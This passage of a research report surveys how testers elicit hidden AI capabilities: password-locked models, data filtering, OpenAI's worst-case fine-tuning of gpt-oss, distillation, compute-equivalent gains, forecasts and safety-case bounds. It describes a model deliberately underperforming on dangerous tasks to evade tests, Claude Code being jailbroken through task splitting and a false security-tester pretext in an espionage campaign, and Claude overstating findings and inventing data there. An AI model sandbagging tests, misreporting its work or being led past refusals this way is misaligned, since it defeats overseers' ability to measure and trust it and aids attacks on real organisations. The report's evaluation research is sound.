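Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, even for the circuit-broken models, and combinations of techniques often did better than one alone. Steering was ineffective. On programming problems, only further training recovered the ability that circuit-breaking had hidden, so a tester who had used only prompts would have concluded that those models could not program.

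### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

A password lock is a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that further training may undo it more easily than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. They had also fine-tuned the strong model on the same task before hiding its ability, which may have made that ability unusually easy to recover. The locked model's weak answers imitated real attempts, which gave reinforcement learning a usable starting point, whereas a model whose ability is hidden naturally may never produce a good attempt.

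To test part of this objection, they trained models with 18 million parameters to apply short chains of arithmetic-like functions. Some models learned the functions before the lock was added, while others had the lock from the start of training. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. This makes it less likely that recovery was easy only because the lock was added late, though results from a toy task in tiny models may not apply to dangerous skills in large ones.

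The failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. If prompting cannot find an ability that researchers planted in a model, testers have little reason to trust it to find one whose existence is uncertain. Recovering a planted ability is weaker evidence that a method works, because the test may be too easy. The experiments also cover only abilities that the model already has, so they can't show what tools or long training runs would add.

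### Removing the knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues ran something close to the missing control. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text on dual-use biology from the data for some of them. A first filter searched for listed terms and passed the roughly 90% of documents that contained too few to be flagged. One version removed every flagged document. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and decided which to keep. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

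The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, but no worse on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas suppression applied after training usually fails within a few hundred steps. This supports the "wrapper" account, since fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge much faster than it teaches knowledge the model never learned.

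The resistance is large compared with other defences but small in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of each model's original training data. The retraining took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, which is roughly nine hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. An attacker could easily do many times more retraining. Collecting suitable text might be harder.

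The filter also does not help when the missing information is placed in the prompt, as a search tool would do, because the filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied this way. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such retrieval.

Filtering may also work less well in models built specifically for biology. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests in which harmful knowledge could persist in these models' hidden layers despite filtering, and common techniques could recover it. This may be because the models can infer part of the missing material from related biological data. If so, removing the dangerous documents does not make a model comparable to one that never had the relevant knowledge.

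### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they judged the model far from that category's threshold and thought a little extra training was unlikely to help much.

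The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide its ability.

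For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public and internal biology questions. Compared with human experts, the model was weakest at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

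For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges in an environment with a command line, security tools and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The biology training raised scores substantially. The table compares the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that does not refuse, with other open-weight models, and with human experts where a baseline exists.

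| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| Faults in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median (42%) |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Within noise of three others | Above the baseline (about 20%) |
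| Faults in unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Not part of this comparison |

Some of the gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On the long-answer test, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, so its original score did not measure what it knew.

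The lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to matter. OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version, shows o3 ahead on the same test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points in o3's favour. A difference of about a point in either direction is within the variation expected between two versions of a model.

Fine-tuning hardly changed hacking ability. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its score was still below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing did not help either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing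 produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from a lack of general competence, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon, which the model had already been trained extensively to avoid. By contrast, METR's GPT-4 comparison, in which post-training raised the score from 5% to 30%, started from a base model that had not yet been post-trained.

The team also tried training on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and having the model choose among several next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to raise the success rate to 75%. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public source code for flaws, but it is much riskier on a live system.

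### How the result entered the release decision

The first of two questions OpenAI had to answer before the release was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to the "High" level in either domain, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level. The argument relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High". But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology only weeks before. The comparison with o3 therefore places the fine-tuned model below "High" but doesn't show how far below.

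OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. But Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared before the release, and OpenAI found that they came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests. It concluded that the release would add little.

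The comparison was uneven, because the team did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. The rivals' true worst case was therefore higher than their scores, so OpenAI's conclusion about added risk is more cautious than it looks. But the total risk can be large even when a release adds little to it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly ahead of the last, could take open-weight models past a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

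Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. One recommendation it declined was to run every evaluation with a stronger scaffold that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from it.

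### What the gpt-oss method leaves out

An attacker with more money could go further than the one OpenAI imagined. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million to $8 million at $2 to $4 an hour. The imagined attacker could spend a sum of the same order of magnitude on extra training alone, which is a large budget for a criminal group but not for a state. A better-funded attacker, such as a state, could resume pre-training with documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues list this as a possible source of further gains, but they also have evidence suggesting that such gains would not come easily. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an otherwise similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

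Better techniques are harder to account for. The team used simple scaffolds, and its training tasks included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The weights have been public since August 2025, so anyone can apply methods that appeared later. The test also covered only two domains. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) refers to a companion framework whose risk limits also cover large-scale persuasion, for which OpenAI did no fine-tuning.

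Tse and colleagues describe fine-tuning tests as giving tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract. In its model card, OpenAI more cautiously describes its own hacking results as likely lower bounds. This wording is more accurate, because attackers may learn to train the model better than OpenAI did.

As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. It attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of shared methods, since even a standard fine-tuning attack varies with the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm. Two developers could both report testing the worst case after doing very different amounts of work.

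In the framework that the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. They cite the release of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as a good example of caution. Vetted security partners tried the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They don't mention adversarial fine-tuning in describing that release. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems, but it does not by itself show what the weights could do after further training.

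### Distillation: ability from a stronger model

An attacker who lacks good training examples can get them from another model. In distillation, a developer gives many tasks to a stronger "teacher" model, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and fine-tunes a "student" model on the results. The s1 experiment did this on a small scale, using worked examples that contained reasoning written by a Google model.

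The most useful teacher model for supplying an open-weight model's training examples may not exist when the developer runs its tests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by a precursor of o3 and saw no improvement. Someone who downloads the same weights today can train them on outputs from models that solve problems o3 could not. Others may therefore be able to add more ability to gpt-oss with each new generation of teachers, although the released weights and published test results stay the same. A stronger teacher will not necessarily help more, however, because in the password experiments, examples that the locked model could not imitate well restored less of its ability.

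Many of these modifications only need to be made once. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can do the difficult training and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They called this the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the six had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale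 AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies consider distillation itself legitimate but object to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and attempts to evade the providers' controls.

The American companies had made similar accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns aimed at Claude's reasoning, tool use and coding, and attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In some of these exchanges, Claude graded answers so that its grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A grader can help a student model improve even where good examples are scarce.

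The accusations don't establish how much the extracted material contributed. The agencies' phrase "critical core" implies that it was a lot, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that each generation of distilled models locks in gains for Chinese developers. But the number of tokens extracted doesn't show how much they contributed. The s1 work suggests that a thousand well-chosen examples can make a large difference, and that billions of tokens may add little if they teach the student model nothing new.

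The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites AISI's July 2026 finding that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in tests from January to September 2025. Distillation could explain this change, but so could open-weight developers improving their own methods or buying more computation.

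OpenAI published an experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), which treats such distillation as both a safety problem and a commercial one. O'Shei (2026) summarises the result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. On coding and defensive security tasks, student models that learned from a teacher's exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries of it, after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning should therefore slow distillation. O'Shei objects that customers also need to see the reasoning, because it often shows the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong.

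The experiment does not measure how much distillation adds overall, because both groups of students learned from a stronger model. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation, one on a teacher's outputs and one only on data the developer could have produced or collected itself.

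## Theory and forecasts: how large unseen gains could be

Experiments measure gains on different benchmarks, and ten points on a hacking test may represent much more or less progress than ten points on a mathematics test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such gains by converting them into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

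### Calculating a compute-equivalent gain

A researcher measures the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, then the score *q* of the same model with the enhancement. The researcher then estimates *C*′, the training compute a model would need to score *q* without the enhancement. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

Suppose, for an invented benchmark, that a plain model's score rises by *b* percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement that adds Δ points then has a gain of

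*C*′/*C* = 10^(Δ/*b*).

If *b* is 20 and a new scaffold raises the score from 40% to 54%, the gain is 10^(14/20), or about 5. On a benchmark where *b* is 10, the same 14 points would give a gain of about 25.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running new experiments. They often looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, a comparison that gives only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on factual questions, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The paper sorts enhancements into five types, and the table gives one example of each, with costs relative to the original model.

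| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
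| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 solutions and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Orca, fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some exceeded 20, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the range as 5 to 20 times in its headline and 5 to 30 in its text. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million. Five times as much training compute would have cost about $250 million, while an enhancement at 1% of the original cost would have cost about $500,000.

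### Where the measure breaks down

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023, and each applies only to particular tasks. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant gain in translation. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 when human raters judged how well it followed them, which is what its training had optimised. It had no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

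The formula also produces very large estimates when extra training hardly raises the score, because *b* is then close to zero. Minerva, a Google model, was fine-tuned on scientific papers and submitted the most common of its answers. Its estimated gain was 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 6 on an easier one. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. A very high estimate may mean that the enhancement is powerful, or only that more training was a poor way to improve at that task.

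The ratio is undefined for some tasks. For example, a bare language model cannot operate laboratory equipment no matter how long its developer trains it, so *C*′ does not exist. The measure therefore works best for suppressed ability and fails for much of the added ability that a safety evaluation has to anticipate.

It isn't safe to multiply the gains from different enhancements. Multiplying the five figures in the table would suggest that a model with all five enhancements performs like one trained with 468,000 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect strongly diminishing returns, but they found few studies that report enhancements both separately and together. One covers AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a version with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of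 the six techniques slightly lowered the score, and the combined gain was equivalent to about 6 times the training compute.

Enhancements should combine better when they correct different errors. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which then answered 3,900 questions about what other people know and believe. Of the questions the model got wrong without a scaffold, 97% were answered correctly with at least one of the scaffolds, and no single scaffold corrected as many. A user would need to know which scaffold to trust on each question to get the full benefit. The best scaffolds also contained explicit rules based on patterns in the benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

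### Forecasting the gap

A developer who wants to allow for later gains needs to know how fast they arrive. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals about 21 months of growth in training compute (log₂5 × 9), and a gain of 20 equals about 39 months. Better training methods would shorten both periods. Researchers who tried to extrapolate compute-equivalent gains over time for risk assessments obtained only very rough rates. They concluded that they had too little data, and called for experiments on how enhancements combine and on benchmarks of dangerous abilities.

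Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to look ahead. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain general quality, after which their scores climb. Snell and colleagues measured quality by pre-training loss *L*, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and described performance as

*A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

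Here *B* is the chance score, *A* is the rate of improvement and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on the task moved *E* towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. With *D* examples, the shift followed

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *m*,

where *k*, *α* and *m* are fitted constants. The team fine-tuned weak models on varying amounts of data, fitted the curve and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a prediction of how good a model must be before it can do the task with prompting alone.

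They fitted the curve with versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks they tried. The method worked on school mathematics and exam questions with models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for success, but on tests of common sense and grammar it worked only with models trained with about half.

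Testers may find the shift itself more useful than the prediction. A model that scores at chance when prompted can do better after fine-tuning, sometimes on only a few hundred examples, so its prompted score is weak evidence of what someone could train it to do. Snell and colleagues do not know whether the fine-tuning brings out a latent skill or speeds up the learning of a new one. They also warn that it may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

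Pimpale and colleagues forecast the gap for agents more directly. They extrapolated the ratings that users give chatbots in blind comparisons and used them to predict benchmark scores. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in the team's simple scaffold, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported results. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

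The outcome is known for this benchmark. SWE-bench separately compares models in the same minimal loop, with only a command line. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists the scores from that comparison, and *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists the scores of more elaborate systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score in the minimal loop in late 2025 and was also the model in the elaborate system in the table.

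| Scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Result in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 74.4% |
| Elaborate | 87% | 79.2% |
| Gap | 33 points | 5 points |

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models and their use of inference compute. The forecast for the simple scaffold was too low, but the elaborate system scored 8 points below its forecast. The team also expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in a minimal scaffold on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months early. The team expected elaborate scaffolds to reach 90% in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, which is consistent with the Vals AI result.

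The comparison is imperfect because the two simple scaffolds were not identical and the benchmark's tests accept some wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* reports that Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0% under stricter tests. This does not change the forecast's accuracy, because the forecast concerned the benchmark's ordinary scoring, but it means the model's real ability was lower than its original score suggested.

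For the hacking benchmark Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. They thought the gap was small because far fewer people had tried to raise Cybench scores. A small gap between ordinary and best results can therefore mean either that little ability remains to be found or that few people have looked for it.

### What newer models have absorbed

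The gap on SWE-bench Verified probably shrank because developers built the old enhancements into their models. Current models learn in training to reason step by step, call tools and check their work. Some narrowing was inevitable as scores approached 100%, but that does not explain all of it, because the share of failures removed also fell. The best public scaffold removed about 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures, while the elaborate system removed only about 19% of Opus 4.5's.

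However, a developer cannot always train a scaffold's benefit into the same model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) put a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, in a scaffold that generated many solutions to competition mathematics problems and merged them step by step. The system scored 43.6% with 85 calls to the model per problem. They then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of these runs and had it answer in a single pass. Its score levelled off near 36%, though a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

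They also proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. Suppose the task is to decide whether any route connects two points in a network of one-way links. A scaffold can repeatedly ask the model whether one point links directly to another and keep a list of the points reached so far. Each question is a trivial lookup, and together the answers solve the problem. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows only polynomially cannot solve the problem for every such network in one short pass, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The result still holds if the model can reason for a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the size of the network of links.

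A scaffold can give a model computing power that its weights lack, so a developer who fine-tunes the model on the scaffold's transcripts and then tests it without the scaffold may underestimate what the full system can do. Much longer reasoning can remove this limit, so a later model that is larger or reasons for longer may well do the work of today's scaffolds itself.

### When elicitation can bound risk

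A safety case needs an upper bound on capability, and even a good forecast gives only an estimate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing alone cannot supply that bound, partly because testers have no way to recognise optimal elicitation and partly because models can learn during use. A model that fails a dangerous task may have most of the component skills and pick up the missing one from material in its prompt. They also doubt the common plan of watching for precursors, which are easier abilities that testers expect to appear before the dangerous ones. A model may move from the precursor to the dangerous ability between two scheduled tests, and a single improvement in elicitation may produce both at once.

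Redwood Research thinks upper bounds can be obtained under certain conditions, and it distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could do with a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model's own behaviour could become if inputs in real use bring out something the tests did not.

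For misuse by people, a red team stands in for the attackers. Let *R* be the set of configurations the red team tries, and *A*(*t*) the set that attackers could build by time *t*. With *s*(*M*, *c*) again the success rate of model *M* in configuration *c*, the test bounds what attackers can do if

max over *R* of *s*(*M*, *c*) ≥ max over *A*(*t*) of *s*(*M*, *c*).

Nobody can check this directly, so the argument depends on comparing how many people there are in each group and how skilled they are. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists.

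The bound weakens as *A*(*t*) grows, because no red team can reproduce the work of the whole machine-learning research community. Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the test as new methods appear. The red team can read the same publications as a lone attacker, so it should keep its lead. This approach works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict the model if a later test reveals a danger.

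Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder, because the model might underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning should correct this if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training signal penalises the underperformance, and the training changes the model's behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, a developer might train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five. If the model underperforms only when asked to collude with other copies of itself, and that task is among the test tasks, the training never penalises the underperformance.

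The training signal can also fail when no person would demonstrate a model's best method. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to imitate the experts might make them worse. A model that holds back on only a few tasks may show an odd pattern of results. If it holds back on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit.

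Like Redwood Research, Barnett and Thiergart allow for a bound on misuse, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing dangerous abilities or important ways to exploit them. They see no comparable bound for a misaligned model acting on its own, because it might use its abilities better than any tester could. Redwood Research treats this as partly an empirical question that tests like the password experiments can help answer. Those experiments can only cover abilities that somebody already knows how to produce, so Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger case for abilities beyond that level.

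### The dispute over a capability overhang

A capability overhang is ability that people could get from existing models but have not yet found a way to. Sceptics doubt that much of it remains, because they think the base model is still the main constraint. Developers now put so much compute into reinforcement learning that it should already have produced most of the gains a clever prompt or scaffold would add, at least on the kinds of task used in training and with the same inference compute. The narrow gap on SWE-bench Verified supports this, as does METR's finding that commercial scaffolds did no better than its own. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) interprets its results in a compatible way, suggesting that the later stages of training help a model use abilities it already has.

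Sceptics also ask for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with a general scaffold. Their opponents reply that nobody can list the techniques that will exist in three years, and that companies move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one thoroughly. Neither argument shows how much ability remains to be found. A better test would be to apply today's best methods to a model that is 12 to 18 months old and see how close it comes to current models.

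The SWE-bench leaderboard contains a small version of this test. EPAM, a software company, entered successive versions of its agent, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, they scored 39.6% in October 2024, 55.4% in December and 62.8% at the end of February 2025. Anthropic released two versions of the model under that name, so part of the first rise may come from the model itself. The second rise, 7.4 points in 11 weeks, looks more like a gain from outside the model. By the following summer, the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.8% in the minimal scaffold, slightly more than EPAM's February agent had scored with the older model.

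The argument from reinforcement learning is much weaker for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as running a small business for several months. Developers can't easily reward success on these tasks, so training may leave more ability untapped. One proposed bound assumes that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on such tasks as it does on the tasks it was trained on. To apply it, a tester would need to match untrained tasks with trained tasks of equal difficulty, and there is no accepted way to do that. Models may also simply be worse at these tasks, in which case better elicitation would help little.

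Dangerous biology may have more in common with hard-to-check tasks than with programming. Companies have little commercial reason to train models for it, and checking an answer can require laboratory work. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, biology scores rose substantially while hacking scores barely changed, although part of the rise came from removing refusals. A small elicitation gap in programming is therefore weak evidence of a small gap in biology.

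Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still matters, but they expect it to matter less relative to other sources of gains. In their view, simple additions such as ordinary tools help less as models improve, while complex systems of cooperating agents can help more. If so, the gap that closed on SWE-bench Verified could open again on longer, more complex work. They consider gains from inference compute the most predictable, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for them. Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict, and gains from restricted assets are harder still. They therefore think it is still hard to base a safety decision on a forecast.

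Their other reply to the sceptics is that cheap gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose ten groups can carry out some attack with the best closed model, and a thousand others have only a weaker open-weight one. A cheap scaffold that brings the weaker model up to the same level increases the number of groups capable of the attack about a hundredfold. A sceptic can answer that those groups would soon have had the ability anyway, since leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in AISI's cyber tests. The scaffold would then give them the ability only months earlier, but defenders may have been counting on those months to repair their systems.

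## Observation after release: what use in the world showed that tests had not

Developers also learn what their models can do by watching how people use them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic released two months later, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it got into a few of them.

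### How the group used Claude

The group wrote a program around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of the model. The program kept track of the whole attack, so each instance saw only a job that looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The hacking tools were overwhelmingly standard and open-source, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model. Goemans and colleagues count the result as a systems gain, like Big Sleep.

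Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before a break-in and before stolen data left a network. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, too many for a person to have directed each one. But Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so if the operators also did work without Claude, the human share was larger than these figures suggest.

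Claude also made mistakes that hindered the group. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it gives no error rate. Its account also contains no logs or technical traces that outsiders could use to check the other figures.

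### What the tests of the time had shown

Anthropic does not say which Claude model the group used or how that model had done in cyber tests before release, so outsiders cannot compare the campaign with a particular score. They can make a rough comparison with The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model completed on its own until Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A tester in September 2025 could have correctly reported that the available models could not carry out such an attack alone. Yet one of those models got into real organisations when people made the main decisions and a program kept track of progress.

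The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of targets. If a system has a 5% chance of getting into any one organisation and each attempt is independent, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a test with ten attempts, and about a 79% chance when used against 30 organisations.

The campaign is good evidence that a system built on Claude could do this work against real networks, which no simulation can establish. Anthropic calls it an escalation from a case it found in June 2025, in which people still directed the intrusions. The campaign is much weaker evidence about what caused this change, which could be a better model, a better program around it or a more skilled group. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the safeguards also failed. A test with the refusals switched off might have revealed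 the same skills.

One case is also weak evidence of how often such campaigns happen. If a provider publishes half of the campaigns it detects, we would expect one published case from two campaigns if it detects all of them, or from twenty if it detects a tenth. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines will not appear in any provider's records.

Anthropic infers that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale. That may be right, but this group was well funded and professionally organised, so its success does not show whether less experienced groups could do the same.

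### Systems that build up knowledge in use

Most current models have fixed weights, so a system can keep what it learns during use only if something outside the weights stores it. A scaffold can save notes, past attempts or useful programs and add them to the model's context next time. In continual learning, the weights usually change. Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a future development, because learning a new task often makes a model worse at old ones (catastrophic forgetting). A model could lose its safety training in the same way, by accident or because a malicious user supplied corrupted data.

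An ordinary test before release cannot detect either kind of gain, because each trial starts from the same clean state. Its score may therefore not describe the system after six months of use. To measure the gain, a tester would have to let the system accumulate experience first, and what it learned would depend on who used it and for what.

The espionage campaign is a documented case of memory in use. Claude kept structured files on what it had found, so it could resume an attack after several days and one operator could take over from another. Anthropic does not report that Claude became better at intrusions as the files grew.

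Other evidence suggests that current agents are poor at learning from experience. In Epoch AI's benchmark based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, agents seem to struggle to take their own notes and draw their own lessons. They also explore very little. By a coarse count, players can build 32 types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its exploratory games. The agents still struggled when the researchers gave them a strategy guide, so bad note-taking cannot be the whole explanation. The idea that accumulated memory could carry a system past a capability threshold remains a conjecture.

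### Many agents working together

A team of agents can divide a job, work on the parts at the same time and keep a separate record for each part. In the campaign, this let a few operators pursue many targets at once. The account does not show that the team could do anything a single instance could not do given more time. A tester can also build a team of agents before release, so this part of the problem is an ordinary elicitation gap.

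Agents that belong to different people are harder to test, because their combined effect depends on how many there are, which models they use and what they are connected to. Goemans and colleagues describe the danger of chain reactions between agents, and the danger that most agents run on one model and so share its flaws.

A test of one agent cannot reveal this second danger, as an example with invented figures shows. Ten banks each use an agent that misreads market data on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten agents fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten run the same model and the same data trigger the flaw in each, the chance is 1%. A test of any one agent would measure a 1% error rate in both cases.

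In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives nearly 2 billion as an upper estimate of how many agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. This is a projection of their number and does not measure what they could do collectively. The claim that large populations of agents will have dangerous abilities of their own is still conjecture.
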